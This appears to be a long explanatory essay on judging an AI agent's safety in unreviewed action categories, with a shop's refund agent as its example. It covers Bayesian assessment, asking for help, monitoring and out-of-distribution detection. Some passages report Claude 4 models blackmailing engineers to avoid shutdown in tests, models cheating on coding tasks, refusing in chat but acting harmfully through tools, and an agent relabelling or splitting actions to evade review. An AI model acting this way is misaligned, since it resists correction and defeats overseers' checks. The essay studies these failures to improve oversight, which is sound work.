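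What a clean test record shows depends on how often the agent can try again and what it loses when it fails. The calculation also assumes that the agent is never more likely to pass a step in deployment than in the tests, whatever has happened before. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues point out that the tests do not check this assumption.

### Using partial prior knowledge

In *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019) respond to the mileage problem by adding prior knowledge, but they object to how Bayesian methods usually add it. A Beta prior specifies the exact probability of every range of failure rates, and nobody knows that much about a new system. When the record contains few or no failures, the made-up details of the prior can determine the result.

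Conservative Bayesian inference requires only a partial statement of prior belief, such as "I am 80% confident that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000." Many different prior distributions fit that statement. The method finds the one that gives the least confidence in the claim after taking the test results into account. If that confidence is high enough to accept the claim, it would also be high enough under any other prior that fits.

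Suppose that the shop's owner is 80% confident that the agent gets at most 0.5% of refunds wrong, and she wants to know how confident she can be that the rate is no higher than 2%. In the worst case, the 80% sits at exactly 0.5%, the highest rate that fits her statement, and the other 20% sits just above 2%. A higher rate than that would be easier to rule out, because an agent that failed more often would be less likely to pass the reviews. After 150 clean reviews, her confidence is

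0.8 × 0.995^150 / (0.8 × 0.995^150 + 0.2 × 0.98^150)

which is 97.5%. Had she started at 10%, the same reviews would have brought her only to 52%. With no reviews, both powers equal 1 and the formula returns the 80% she began with.

Zhao and colleagues applied the method to self-driving cars, with the goal of showing at 95% confidence that the cars match human drivers' death rate. An assessor who starts out 90% confident that the cars are a hundred times safer than human drivers needs 69 million miles without a death, a quarter of the 275 million that Kalra and Paddock calculated. An assessor who starts out only 10% confident needs 476 million, so the method can require more evidence than the rule of three as well as less. No number of miles without a death can support a claim of a lower death rate than the one in the assessor's starting belief, because nothing in that belief favours any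 lower rate.

The result depends heavily on the starting confidence, which needs its own evidence. In *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) suggest asking what fraction of similar systems, checked in a similar way, turned out to be free of dangerous faults after long use. They are most hopeful about simple safety mechanisms, such as one that stops a car, which engineers can verify without relying on machine learning. The shop's equivalent might be a short program that blocks any refund larger than the original payment. That could justify high confidence that the shop won't overpay, but not that refunds will go to the right customer.

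Evidence from related work can also help where the record is empty. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) applies conservative Bayesian inference to a self-driving car that moves to a new area with fewer difficult situations. The assessor starts 80% confident in the car and assumes a link between its safety in the two areas. After 500 failure-free scenarios in the old area, confidence for the new one is above 80% before the car has driven there. With 200 failure-free scenarios in the new area, increasing the number in the old area from none to 1,000 raises confidence from 84% to about 90%, but it levels off there.

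A conservative estimate here is one that uses a worst-case prior. In *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, Salako and Muhammad (2025) stress that this prior changes with the claim and isn't what the assessor believes. The worst case for "the failure rate is below 2%" differs from the worst case for "the next 100 refunds will all be correct", so a shop can't calculate one cautious figure and reuse it for every claim. The usual version of the method also assumes that failures are independent, and Salako and Muhammad cite work showing that even small departures from independence can change the result significantly.

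### Uncertainty and expected harm

An empty record is consistent with a wide range of failure rates, but that alone doesn't make the expected harm high. The expected harm of an action is the average failure rate multiplied by the average cost of a failure. Suppose a fault in either a draft reply or a supplier email costs the shop $50. The drafts have a fault rate of 1.2%, so their expected harm is 60 cents each. If draft replies are the best available guide to supplier emails, the expected harm of an email is also 60 cents, even though nobody has reviewed one.

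The expected harm depends on the prior evidence. If the closest comparison were a category with a 5% fault rate, the expected harm would be $2.50 per email. With a 0.2% fault rate, it would be 10 cents, less than for the well-reviewed drafts. Starting from a Beta(1, 1) prior would give $25, but only because that prior's expected fault rate is 50%.

Missing reviews widen the range of likely fault counts. In a category with a known fault rate of 1.2%, 100 actions have about a 0.7% chance of containing five or more faults and a 30% chance of containing none. If 1.2% is only the average of the starting Beta(0.48, 39.52) distribution, those chances rise to about 7% and 54%. Five or more faults become more likely because the agent may turn out to be bad at this kind of email and keep making mistakes. Both categories average 1.2 faults per 100 actions, but a shop that could absorb one or two bad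 orders and not five would have reason to treat them differently.

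## The arguments for and against caution in unchecked categories

The estimate of 60 cents of expected harm per supplier email depended on the assumption that supplier emails resemble draft replies. Without such an assumption, an agent can't use its experience to judge an action it has never tried. Suppose it can choose between two untried actions. One leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever, and nothing the agent has seen indicates which is which. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, call this the "Heaven or Hell" problem. No method of learning by trial and error can guarantee a good result, because an agent that avoids untried actions may miss the best one available, and trying one may be ruinous.

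Much of the theory of machine learning avoids the problem by assuming that agents can recover from every mistake. That is reasonable for a program learning a video game, which can start again after each loss, but not for a self-driving car, which can't make up for a crash by driving well afterwards. Some measures of success also hide the problem. If researchers judge an agent only by how well it does from its current position, an agent permanently stuck in a terrible situation counts as a success, because no action available to it is better than any other.

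An agent can avoid the problem if it knows enough in advance to rule out the ruinous action, or if it can ask someone who does. Sending an action to a reviewer is a way of asking, so the most precise arguments for caution in unchecked categories come from research on agents that ask for help.

### An agent that plans for the worst

*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes an agent designed for this situation. The agent has a large collection of world-models, each a complete hypothesis about what follows from every action. It assigns each world-model a probability and updates those probabilities after every observation.

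To choose an action, the agent ranks the world-models by probability and keeps the most probable ones until their combined probability exceeds a set threshold, β. It values each plan at the lowest reward the plan would bring under any of these models, then picks the plan with the highest value. As β gets closer to 1, the agent also considers less probable disasters.

For example, suppose the shop's agent had two world-models. It assigns a probability of 90% to the first, in which supplier emails are harmless, and 10% to the second, in which the first supplier email ruins the shop. If β is 0.8, the agent keeps only the first model and sends the email when it looks useful. If β is 0.95, it keeps both, and a plan to send the email has a worst case of zero. The 5,000 draft replies don't change the models' probabilities, because both models predict the same results for draft replies.

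An agent like this would rarely try anything new by itself, so Cohen and Hutter gave it a mentor, who may be a person. At each step, the agent samples one world-model and one hypothesis about the mentor's behaviour, in proportion to their probabilities, and uses them to calculate how much reward the mentor would get. The mentor chooses the action if that reward exceeds the agent's own worst-case reward by more than a random margin, or if every plan has a worst-case reward of zero.

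Cohen and Hutter proved that the agent eventually does at least as well as its mentor and that the probability of asking falls to zero. Their main safety result concerns events that have never happened. Let E be such an event, and consider a world-model that matches the real world exactly until E occurs and then predicts zero reward forever. Until E occurs, no observation can favour the truth over this model. An agent pessimistic enough to keep the model will therefore avoid causing E. The probability that E never happens for the first time through the agent's own choice is at least

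1 − (1 − β)/w

where w is the probability that the agent gave this model at the start. If w is 10% and β is 0.999, the result is 99%. If w is one in a million, β would have to be within one hundred-millionth of 1 to give the same assurance.

This result is attractive because nobody has to foresee or describe the disaster. But it requires that the real world is among the agent's models and that E is simple enough for such models to represent. The calculations are also impractical except with very simple world-models, and the proof sets no limit on how long the agent may take to catch up with its mentor.

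The guarantee doesn't distinguish good events from bad ones either. A pessimistic enough agent would be as reluctant to send the shop's first email to a supplier as to leak a password for the first time. Cohen and Hutter mention Gaskett's 2003 experiments, in which extreme pessimism did more harm than good.

### Asking constantly or causing a catastrophe

An agent that asks for help must stop asking at some point if it is to save anyone work. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) model an agent that risks catastrophe, meaning any irreparable harm, at each step and learns only by asking a mentor. They prove that if the share of steps at which the agent asks falls towards zero, its chance of causing a catastrophe approaches 100% in the worst case, even if the mentor would certainly have avoided one.

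The proof places all possible situations on a line and divides the line into sections. In each section one of two actions is safe, and knowing which is safe in one section doesn't help predict which is safe in the next. Each wrong choice is only slightly dangerous, but the agent makes very many of them. Suppose there are 10,000 sections and a million steps, and the agent asks 1,000 questions. It never asks about at least 9,000 of the sections, so it has to guess at about 900,000 steps and is wrong at about 450,000 of them. If a wrong guess has, on average, a 1 in 40,000 chance of causing a catastrophe, the agent has about a 1 in 77,000 chance of getting through all million steps without one.

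The catastrophe here comes from a great many small risks, so an unchecked category can be unsafe even if each action carries little risk, when the agent acts in it constantly. But this is a worst case, in which the right answers follow no pattern from one section to the next, whereas a shop's refund rules do follow patterns. The theorem shows that an agent needs some assumption connecting the situations it has asked about with those it hasn't, but not that such assumptions are usually false.

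### Asking only in unfamiliar situations

The same paper shows that an agent can succeed if an ordinary learning algorithm could learn the mentor's rule in a setting where mistakes are harmless. The 2025 follow-up extends this result to agents that must also earn rewards where some mistakes are irreversible.

At each step, an ordinary learning algorithm proposes an action. The agent looks for the most similar earlier situation in which it asked for help and the mentor chose that action. If that situation is close enough to the current one, the agent takes the action. Otherwise it asks the mentor, does what the mentor would do, and stores the situation with the answer. It also occasionally asks at random, even in familiar situations, so that the learning algorithm keeps improving.

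A new situation is familiar only if it resembles one in which the mentor gave an answer. Actions the agent took without asking don't count, however many there were. By this standard, deletions are as unfamiliar to the shop's agent, which has made twelve without review, as supplier emails, which it has never sent.

The algorithm depends on a similarity assumption, which Plaut and colleagues call local generalization. Let μ(s, a) be the chance of avoiding catastrophe after taking action a in situation s, and let m(s) be the mentor's choice in s. For any two situations s and s′,

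|μ(s, m(s)) − μ(s, m(s′))| ≤ L × distance(s, s′)

where L is a constant. In words, copying the mentor's answer from a similar situation costs little, and the possible cost grows with the distance between the two. A spot of 3 mm on an X-ray and one of 3.1 mm probably call for the same treatment. If the risk of cancer jumped at 3 mm, a good measure of distance would have to place them far apart.

The algorithm also needs to know what family of rules the mentor's rule belongs to, and the mentor has to be available at every step. If all this holds, the guarantee concerns two quantities. One is regret, the difference between the total reward that the mentor and the agent would earn from the same starting point. The other is the number of questions. Over T steps, both grow roughly no faster than

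T^((2n+1)/(2n+2))

where n is the number of dimensions needed to describe a situation. The exponent is below 1, so over a long enough period the average regret per step and the share of steps with a question both fall towards zero.

They may fall very slowly. For a million steps, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, the formula gives about 3% of the steps if there is one dimension (n = 1), 53% if there are ten and 93% if there are 100. Describing a refund could easily take ten dimensions, such as the amount, the reason, the payment method and the customer's history.

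Plaut and colleagues say their algorithm is not ready for practical use. It has to measure distances perfectly, which amounts to recognizing every unfamiliar situation without error, and nobody can do that yet. They expect that the agent would need to ask far fewer questions if it started with a set of earlier answers. A shop's reviewed refunds could serve as those answers.

### How closely deployed agents match the theory

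The agent in this theory starts with no knowledge, while a language model has learned a great deal about refunds and suppliers before it starts work at a shop. The theory also allows that any untried action could be irreparable, but a shop can keep backups of deleted accounts and limit the size of every payment. Both differences make caution less necessary than the theorems imply.

Other differences point the opposite way. The mentor in the theory answers every question immediately, while a shop's reviewer may be busy or click "approve" without reading. The theory guarantees only that the agent's results will be close to the mentor's, so an agent with a careless reviewer can be careless too. The theoretical agent sees everything relevant about its situation, while the shop's agent may not know that a supplier treats any mention of a quantity as an order.

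The numbers in the theorems therefore don't apply to a shop, but the reasoning about evidence does. Success in one category is a reason to trust the agent in another only if something connects the two. The usual candidate is that the same model does both jobs, but whether that is enough depends on what the model has learned.

### Pursuing the wrong goal competently

An agent can fail in a new setting because it lacks the skill, or because it keeps its skill but uses it for the wrong purpose. Researchers call the second kind of failure goal misgeneralization. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) gave the first experimental demonstrations, using small neural networks that played simple video games.

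In CoinRun, an agent runs through a level full of obstacles and earns a reward for reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right end of the level. When the researchers moved it, the agent still avoided the obstacles skilfully but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end. In another game, agents earned rewards for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. They trained in levels with twice as many chests as keys. In test levels with twice as many keys as chests, they often collected all the keys before opening the remaining chests, although the extra keys were useless.

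*International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) still uses the coin example to illustrate the problem, and later work has found the same pattern. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) checked whether agents with low scores in changed levels had become incompetent, and found that they could still pursue the substitute goal. Such agents can work steadily towards a bad result, whereas confused agents mostly cause accidents.

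*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) uses the term "goal-environment ambiguity" for cases where two goals produce the same behaviour in training but different behaviour elsewhere. Suppose the shop's agent has learned either to pay customers what the shop owes them or to make complaints stop. Both goals lead to the same $5 credit for a late parcel, so 150 clean reviews of such credits would provide no evidence about which goal the agent has. The goals differ when a customer asks for an account deletion, because falsely confirming the deletion would stop the complaint without giving the customer what the shop owes them.

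Reviewing a few cases in which the goals conflict might help, though more clean reviews of the same kind wouldn't. Langosco and colleagues found that the CoinRun agent went after the coin much more reliably when the coin was in a random place in just 2% of its training levels. That experiment changed what the agent learned, whereas a shop's review usually only shows what its agent has already learned. Still, the shop may learn more from ten disputed refunds that test the agent's priorities than from another hundred late parcels.

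### Whether good conduct carries over

The networks in the games were trained from scratch on one narrow task. Language models learn from a huge range of text, so an agent built on one might handle deletions carefully if it handles refunds carefully. Tests of language models only partly support this.

*Behavior Beyond Text* (Gupta, Saha et al., 2026) compared how five models respond to harmful requests in chat and when they have tools. It used 2,304 prompts in finance, healthcare, education and law, with tools for tasks such as making wire transfers and changing grades. A program checked each tool call for forbidden actions, such as skipping a required approval. The models refused 44% to 76% of the harmful requests in chat. When they had tools, they made an unsafe tool call on 10% to 52% of the requests they had refused in chat.

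This result is limited because the versions with tools also named specific tools, so the wording changed along with the setting, and because the models were all much weaker than the best agents available in late 2026. Adding safety reminders to the instructions helped some models more than others. Compared with neutral instructions, the reminders cut the rate from 25% to 3% for Google's Gemma 3 27B, but only from 63% to 39% for Alibaba's Qwen3-14B.

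In *Mind the GAP*, Cartagena and Teixeira (2026) found that all six models they tested sometimes refused a harmful request in text while carrying it out through a tool call. Even with safety instructions, 219 such cases remained.

Anthropic found a similar gap in its own models and a way to close it. In fictional scenarios, Claude 4 models had blackmailed engineers to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn et al., 2026) attributes this mainly to safety training that consisted almost entirely of chat without tools. In one experiment, the researchers trained a model on conversations in which Claude advised users about their own ethical dilemmas. These conversations involved no tools and did not resemble the blackmail test, yet 3 million tokens (words or parts of words) of them improved the test results as much as 85 million tokens of scenarios written to resemble the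 test.

Good conduct carried over from chat to tools, but how much depended on what the training taught. When Kutasov and colleagues trained a model on test-like scenarios in which the assistant simply avoided the bad action, misconduct fell only from 22% to 15%. When the assistant in the scenarios also explained its ethical reasoning, misconduct fell to about 3%. Good test results could also be misleading. Training on test-like scenarios brought Claude Sonnet 4.5's blackmail rate close to zero, but in situations far from that training, the model misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, a later model.

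Bad conduct can carry over as well. *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment* (2026) describes earlier findings that training a model on a narrow kind of bad example, such as harmful advice, can make it misbehave much more broadly. The blog post *Reward Mismatches in RL Cause Emergent Misalignment*, by thezvi, covers an Anthropic experiment in which a model learned to cheat on coding tasks and then misbehaved in other ways. Chat-based safety training made the model behave well in chat-like tests, but it still misbehaved when working as an agent. More varied safety training was effective.

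These results justify giving some histories more weight than others, but not treating every new category as if the agent had no history. In the formula for borrowing evidence, κ sets how many reviews a related category's record counts for. A high κ seems reasonable when small refunds inform an estimate for slightly larger ones, because the agent uses the same tool and follows the same rules. The evidence supports a much lower κ when good behaviour in writing is used to predict good behaviour with tools, as it would be if the shop relied on draft replies to judge account deletions. A serious fault in one category may also be a reason to check others, especially if the model's training caused it.

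### Consequences and history

Another objection is that permissions should depend on the cost of a mistake, regardless of the agent's history. The designs from AWS and GitLab work largely this way. A small calculation shows where this is right. Suppose that asking a reviewer costs the shop $1 and that reviewers catch every fault. Asking is then worthwhile if the failure rate times the cost of a failure exceeds $1. With the starting tally based on draft replies, the average failure rate is 1.2% before any reviews and about 0.25% after 150 clean ones. The shop should therefore ask about an unreviewed action if a failure would cost more than about $83, and about a well-reviewed one if it would cost more than about $400.

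The record changes the decision only between $83 and $400. Below that range, the agent can act alone, and above it, a reviewer should look at the action. A shop with many low-stakes actions and a few very dangerous ones could ignore its oversight record most of the time and lose little. A shop with many actions within the range would waste a lot of reviews or accept a lot of avoidable harm if it ignored its record.

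The calculation also assumes that the shop knows how much harm a failure would do, which is often uncertain too in a category nobody has examined. The shop may classify supplier emails as low-risk because they are only messages, then discover at the first review that the agent has agreed to a minimum order. Checking an action can therefore correct the shop's estimates of both its consequences and the agent's reliability.

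### Harm from refusing and waiting

Caution can also cause harm. If a stranger has taken over a customer's account, the customer may need the shop to act at once, and an hour's wait for a reviewer gives the stranger another hour in the account. In ordinary cases, delay can cost more than it saves. If waiting for approval costs the shop an average of $2 per supplier email, that is more than the 60 cents of expected harm that approval could prevent.

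A model can appear safe in tests because it rarely acts. Cohere's Command R 7B had the lowest rate of unsafe calls among the models that Gupta and colleagues tested, but it seldom used its tools, calling one for only 40% of harmless requests, compared with 83% for Meta's Llama 3.1 70B. Whenever it called a tool for a harmful request in the standard tool setting, the call was unsafe. The researchers also strengthened a signal inside each model that they had linked to refusal. This nearly eliminated unsafe calls only at settings that also suppressed harmless tool use or damaged the models' output.

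Theoretical work on when agents should ask for help leaves out most of the drawbacks of asking. Plaut and colleagues count questions separately from reward and note that it is unclear how to weigh the two. They also assume that a mentor answers the agent's questions before the situation can get worse. A proof that the agent asks less often over time doesn't show that its early questions are worth the delay.

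This objection is stronger against refusing than against asking, since a refusal helps nobody and adds nothing to the record. It is weaker still when the agent can do something reversible while it waits. With the stolen account, the agent could suspend access immediately and leave the deletion to a reviewer. If the suspension was a mistake, the shop can lift it within minutes. But some actions have no safe substitute, and if waiting is likely to do more harm than a mistake, the lack of earlier reviews isn't a good enough reason to wait.

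### New labels for old actions

A rule that treats unchecked categories more strictly also gives people and agents a reason to avoid them. An agent rewarded for finishing tasks without help might learn to offer store credit, which reviewers have checked many times, to customers who should get a bank refund. It might split a $90 refund into two $45 refunds, a size reviewers have sampled. A vendor might present a new tool for deleting accounts as an update to its tool for editing them, so that deletions inherit the editing tool's good record. There is little direct evidence about whether vendors do this, but economists have studied a similar problem with online identities.

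*The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 2001) models a community where anyone can escape a bad reputation by taking a new name. In each round, players meet in random pairs and can cooperate or cheat. Two cooperators get 1 point each, and two cheaters get nothing. A player who cheats a cooperator gets 2 points, and the victim loses 1. In every round, a share α of the players leave and newcomers replace them.

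If players can't change their names, almost everyone can cooperate and fully trust newcomers, because the other players will punish anyone who cheats. If players can change names freely, a cheater can return under a new name and be trusted as a newcomer again. The community could respond by stopping all cooperation as soon as anyone cheats, but then a single mistake or one malicious player would end cooperation for everyone.

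A sturdier solution is for newcomers to "pay their dues". Established players sometimes cheat newcomers, who have to put up with it, and they do so just often enough that starting over isn't worthwhile. The average score per round then falls from 1 to about

1 − α/(2 − α)

If players stay for ten rounds on average, α is 0.1 and the loss is about 5%. Friedman and Resnick proved that in a large population where players occasionally make mistakes, no other stable arrangement does substantially better. Real dues can be milder, as when eBay sellers might wait for a new buyer's check to clear before sending the goods.

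Newcomers in this model are no less honest than anyone else. They start with low trust because otherwise cheaters could return as newcomers without penalty, and honest newcomers bear part of the burden. The same reasoning could justify caution towards a new action category even if the agent would probably do well in it, but only if a vendor could otherwise escape a bad record by changing a label.

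The shop can make that harder. Friedman and Resnick suggest identifiers that each person can obtain only once per community, without revealing who they are. They prefer these to entry fees, which may keep out poorer members and still fail to deter rich ones. A shop doesn't need the cryptography their proposal uses, because it can assign the labels itself. It can define a deletion by what happens to the account rather than by the name of the tool, and add up all refunds on an order so that two $45 refunds count as $90. Reviewers who read whole tasks can also notice when a customer got store credit instead of the refund they were due.

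With these measures in place, the shop no longer needs to distrust a new category just to discourage relabelling. It may still want to review the first actions in that category to learn how well the agent performs. In Friedman and Resnick's model, dues only discourage cheating, because reputation there has nothing to do with skill. Reviewing the agent's first twenty supplier emails would also take people's time, but it would give the shop twenty results for a row that is now empty.

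## Detecting that an action is unlike those already checked

If the shop wants a reviewer to see the agent's first few actions of a new kind, its software has to recognize those actions before they run. Methods that flag an input or action unlike those in a reference set are called out-of-distribution detection. What they flag depends on the reference set. For an agent, the obvious choices are the model's training data, the agent's past actions, and only those past actions that someone reviewed.

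### Three reference sets

Deleting an account is routine by two of these standards. The model has almost certainly seen many examples of it in training, and the agent has deleted twelve accounts at the shop. But no reviewed action resembles a deletion. A detector that compared a thirteenth deletion with the agent's past actions would find twelve close matches and raise no alarm. If the agent had made the same mistake in all twelve, the detector might raise its first alarm when the agent deleted an account correctly.

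Reviewers may also have checked a kind of action that is missing from the training data. Suppose the shop's programmers wrote their own refund tool after the developer had finished training the model. The training data contain no uses of that tool, but reviewers have checked 150 calls to it.

| Action | In the training data | Among the agent's past actions | Among the reviewed actions |
|---|---|---|---|
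| $10 refund through the shop's own tool | No | Yes | Yes |
| Account deletion | Almost certainly | Yes | No |
| Email to a supplier | Almost certainly | No | No |

Only the last column concerns oversight. A standard novelty detector compares each action with the training data or a log of past runs, so a shop that installed one to find unchecked actions would miss the deletions.

### Looking up the category

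The simplest method is to look up the number of reviews for the action's category in the oversight record and flag the action if that number is below the shop's chosen minimum. With a minimum of one review, this method flags every deletion and every supplier email.

Comparing actions by category fails when actions in the same category differ in a way that matters, such as the size of a refund, or when an action is mislabeled. The other methods are meant to detect differences that nobody has defined a category for.

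### Confidence and entropy

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and software can treat a lack of confidence as a sign that the situation is unfamiliar. One common measure is entropy,

H = −Σ p log₂ p

where the sum runs over the options and p is the probability of each. A model split evenly between approving and refusing a refund has an entropy of 1 bit. At 99% to 1%, the entropy is only 0.08 bits. Another approach is to ask the model to state its confidence as a number from 0 to 100. The designer usually collects scores from ordinary runs and sets the threshold at a percentile, for example flagging any action with a higher entropy than 95% of ordinary ones.

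These scores measure how uncertain the model is about its choice, and Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that this is not the same as whether the input is unfamiliar. A program trained only to tell cats from dogs may label an airplane a dog with high confidence. They tested 14 image classifiers with thresholds that let through 95% of familiar images, and on average more than 60% of unfamiliar images also got through. A language model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another did worse, letting through more than 90% of the examples from two other datasets. The classifiers were also often uncertain about familiar photos that showed several objects, because more than one label was correct.

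With agents, the timing of the score matters too. In *Last Step Matters*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) had five models answer difficult research questions by searching the web and give a confidence score at every step. They tested how well these scores, and measures based on token probabilities, predicted failure. They used AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen failed run gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen successful one, so guessing gives 0.5. Stated confidence had an average AUROC of 0.85 at the final step, but halfway through, neither it nor any of the token-probability measures exceeded 0.60.

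They attribute much of this to agents changing direction. On one set of questions, 87% of runs contained at least one detectable change of approach, with an average of 8.5 per run. Confidence in an approach that the agent later drops is weak evidence about the final answer. An abandoned search does no harm, but a shop's agent may send a bank transfer in the middle of a task, and the shop needs a warning before it does. Confidence can also stay high throughout a failure. *TRACER* (2026), a method for estimating an agent's uncertainty over a whole task, starts from the observation that token probabilities may look fine while an agent is stuck in a loop or misusing a tool.

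### Distance to stored examples

Another method describes each action as a list of numbers and measures how far a new action lies from stored ones. The numbers can be plain features, such as the amount of a refund, or an embedding, which is a list computed by a neural network so that similar texts get similar numbers. A widely used measure is the Mahalanobis distance,

d = √((x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ))

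where x is the new action, μ is the average of the stored ones, and Σ describes how much their features vary, separately and together. With a single feature, d is just the number of standard deviations from the average. If reviewed refunds averaged $12 with a standard deviation of $5, a $90 refund would score 15.6. The shop could hold back some reviewed refunds and set the threshold at the distance that 95% of them fall within.

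Unlike the model's confidence, this distance can measure missing oversight, because the shop decides which examples to store. If it stores only reviewed actions, the twelve unreviewed deletions can't make the next one look familiar. Similarly, in the theory of asking for help, an agent acts alone only near situations in which its mentor has given an answer.

The difficulty is choosing features that separate unfamiliar cases from familiar ones. Li, Lu and colleagues trained a network to distinguish airplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. Training had not required the network to learn how dogs differ from cats, and the Mahalanobis distance separated dogs from the familiar classes barely better than guessing, with an AUROC of 0.54. Irrelevant features also caused errors. In larger image models, keeping only the most useful features raised the AUROC by more than 10 percentage points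 on average. But the useful features differed from one kind of unfamiliar image to another, and finding them required examples of the images the detector was supposed to catch.

A shop that uses text embeddings to compare new actions with checked ones could miss a dangerous action and flag a harmless one. Two $45 refunds may differ only in a few digits of the bank account number, and one of them may go to a thief. An embedding would probably place the two refunds very close together, but it might place a harmless reply in an unusual dialect far from every action already checked.

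### Models of normal behaviour

A one-class model learns only from examples of normal behaviour, so it suits a shop that has recorded few faults. Deep SVDD, for instance, trains a neural network to map normal examples into the smallest possible sphere, then scores each new example by its distance from the centre. The threshold is again usually a percentile of the normal examples' scores.

In *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures*, Dubey (2026) built monitors of this kind and tested them on 2,823 agent runs. At each step, the monitors received the text the agent produced, the uncertainty of its tokens, and facts such as which tool it used and how long the step took. They produced a running score, and Dubey set the alarm threshold using successful runs kept out of training.

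The monitors depended heavily on the agent they were calibrated on. One that Dubey calibrated on Qwen2.5 7B did about as well as guessing on Llama 3.1 8B (AUROC 0.53), even though the tasks and tools were the same, and it raised alarms on 75% of the normal Llama runs. Recalibrating it on Llama runs raised the AUROC to 0.89. A company that switched models would therefore need to collect new runs, and someone would have to check that they were normal. If the company used unreviewed logs instead, the monitor would count any fault the agent regularly commits as normal.

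### Whole sequences of actions

An action can look ordinary by itself and still be wrong for the task, so some detectors examine the task and all the steps in order. *Trajectory Guard* (Advani, 2026) tested this on agents' plans, half of which contained one to three wrong steps inserted by GPT-5. In one, a customer's request about phone plans also led to a search for new apps. Three standard one-class methods, given a single average embedding of all the steps, had F1 scores between 0.53 and 0.69. F1 combines the share of alerts that are right with the share of faults caught, and a perfect detector scores 1. These methods scored lower because averaging diluted the wrong steps among the good ones. A network that processed the steps in order and compared them with the task scored 0.92.

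Advani chose the threshold that gave the highest F1 on a separate set of plans with similar inserted errors, so the threshold is tuned to the kinds of errors GPT-5 produced. But the network also caught 86% of 3,802 faulty runs from an outside security benchmark, which is some evidence that it can detect other kinds. Its F1 was 0.87 on plans of eleven or more steps, compared with 0.96 on plans of two to five.

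A detector can also classify a sequence directly, without a score or threshold. *TrajAD* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trained a small language model on more than 60,000 sequences, half with an error inserted, to detect whether a sequence was faulty and locate where it first went wrong. The model caught 82% of faulty sequences, and 83% of its alerts were right. It located the faulty step 54% of the time, compared with 6% for the same model without the training. When the researchers left one of the five subject areas out of the training, the model still detected faults in that area almost as well, but the share it located correctly fell from 53% to 38%.

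Neither detector uses information about whether actions were reviewed. If the normal examples included account deletions, both would probably accept the shop's next deletion, even if no reviewer had ever seen one there.

### Asking for help in games

A detector may distinguish familiar from unfamiliar cases in a test and still raise its alarm too late to be useful. Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues showed this in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (2024), using CoinRun, the game in which agents had learned to run to the right end of a level instead of to the coin. They moved the coin and let the agent ask for help. Each time it asked, a second agent, which had trained with the coin in random places, acted as supervisor and chose the action for that step.

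The researchers tested each method on 1,000 randomly generated levels. Five methods used the agent's scores for its possible actions: the highest probability, the probability of the chosen action, the raw score behind each of these, and the entropy. The researchers set thresholds at percentiles from the training levels, and a threshold at the 20th percentile made the agent ask for help at about 20% of steps. Two other methods applied Deep SVDD, one to the screen image and the other to the agent's internal representation of it.

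With all seven methods, the agent reached the coin more often than it did without help. But an agent that asked for help equally often, at random times, did significantly better than agents using the five action-based methods and about as well as one using Deep SVDD. With the action-based methods, the agent mostly asked for help at the right-hand wall, after it had already run past the coin. Random requests came throughout the level, so some came in time.

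To find out how much better an agent could do, the researchers trained two more policies for deciding when to ask, using the levels with the moved coin. The policy that saw the screen far outperformed every other method. It asked at 11.4% of the steps when the coin was present and never when it was absent. The policy that saw only the first agent's internal representation also did very well, but it asked less when the coin was present than when it was absent, and it tended to ask near ledges. Trinh and colleagues concluded that the first agent's representation probably did not include the coin. A detector that uses only an agent's internal representation can't flag something the agent has learned to leave out of it.

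*Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) extended the comparison to 19 environments, including mazes, video games and simulated robot arms. Its benchmark, YRC-Bench, subtracts a penalty for every step at which the agent uses the expert. The study tested 23 methods and more than 2,600 policies. No method came first in more than three environments, and asking the expert at random, at a rate tuned beforehand, beat more sophisticated methods in several. Methods based on action scores significantly outperformed Deep SVDD in 10 of the 19.

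None of these results was close to the best achievable. Policies that the researchers trained under the test conditions did substantially better in 10 environments, though a real agent would not have that advantage. The best of these policies usually had access to both the raw observations and the agent's internal signals.

These agents were small networks trained on a single task, so the numbers may not apply to language models. But any organization can make the same comparison with asking at random. If a detector sends 50 actions a week to reviewers, the organization can also send them 50 picked at random and see which group contains more faults.

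### Unfamiliar actions, faulty actions and false alarms

Even a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs would make mistakes if used to detect faults. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, describe an image classifier that correctly classified 94% of ordinary photos and 80% of brightened ones. A detector that rejected every brightened photo would discard four correct answers for each wrong one and still miss the errors on ordinary photos. *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (2022) criticizes researchers who say their detectors are meant to catch a classifier's mistakes but test only whether they catch outliers.

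When harmful actions are rare, most alerts will be false even if the detector is fairly accurate. Suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions, of which 10 are harmful, and a detector flags 80% of the harmful actions and 5% of the harmless ones. The detector will catch 8 harmful actions, miss 2, and raise about 500 false alerts.

In general, if h is the share of actions that are harmful, c the share of harmful actions that the detector catches and f its false-alarm rate, the share of alerts that are true is

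hc / (hc + (1 − h)f)

The next table shows how this share changes with each input.

| Harmful actions in 10,000 | Share caught | False-alarm rate | Total alerts | True alerts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 80% | 5% | 508 | 1.6% |
| 10 | 80% | 0.5% | 58 | 14% |
| 100 | 80% | 5% | 575 | 14% |
| 10 | 95% | 32% | 3,206 | 0.3% |

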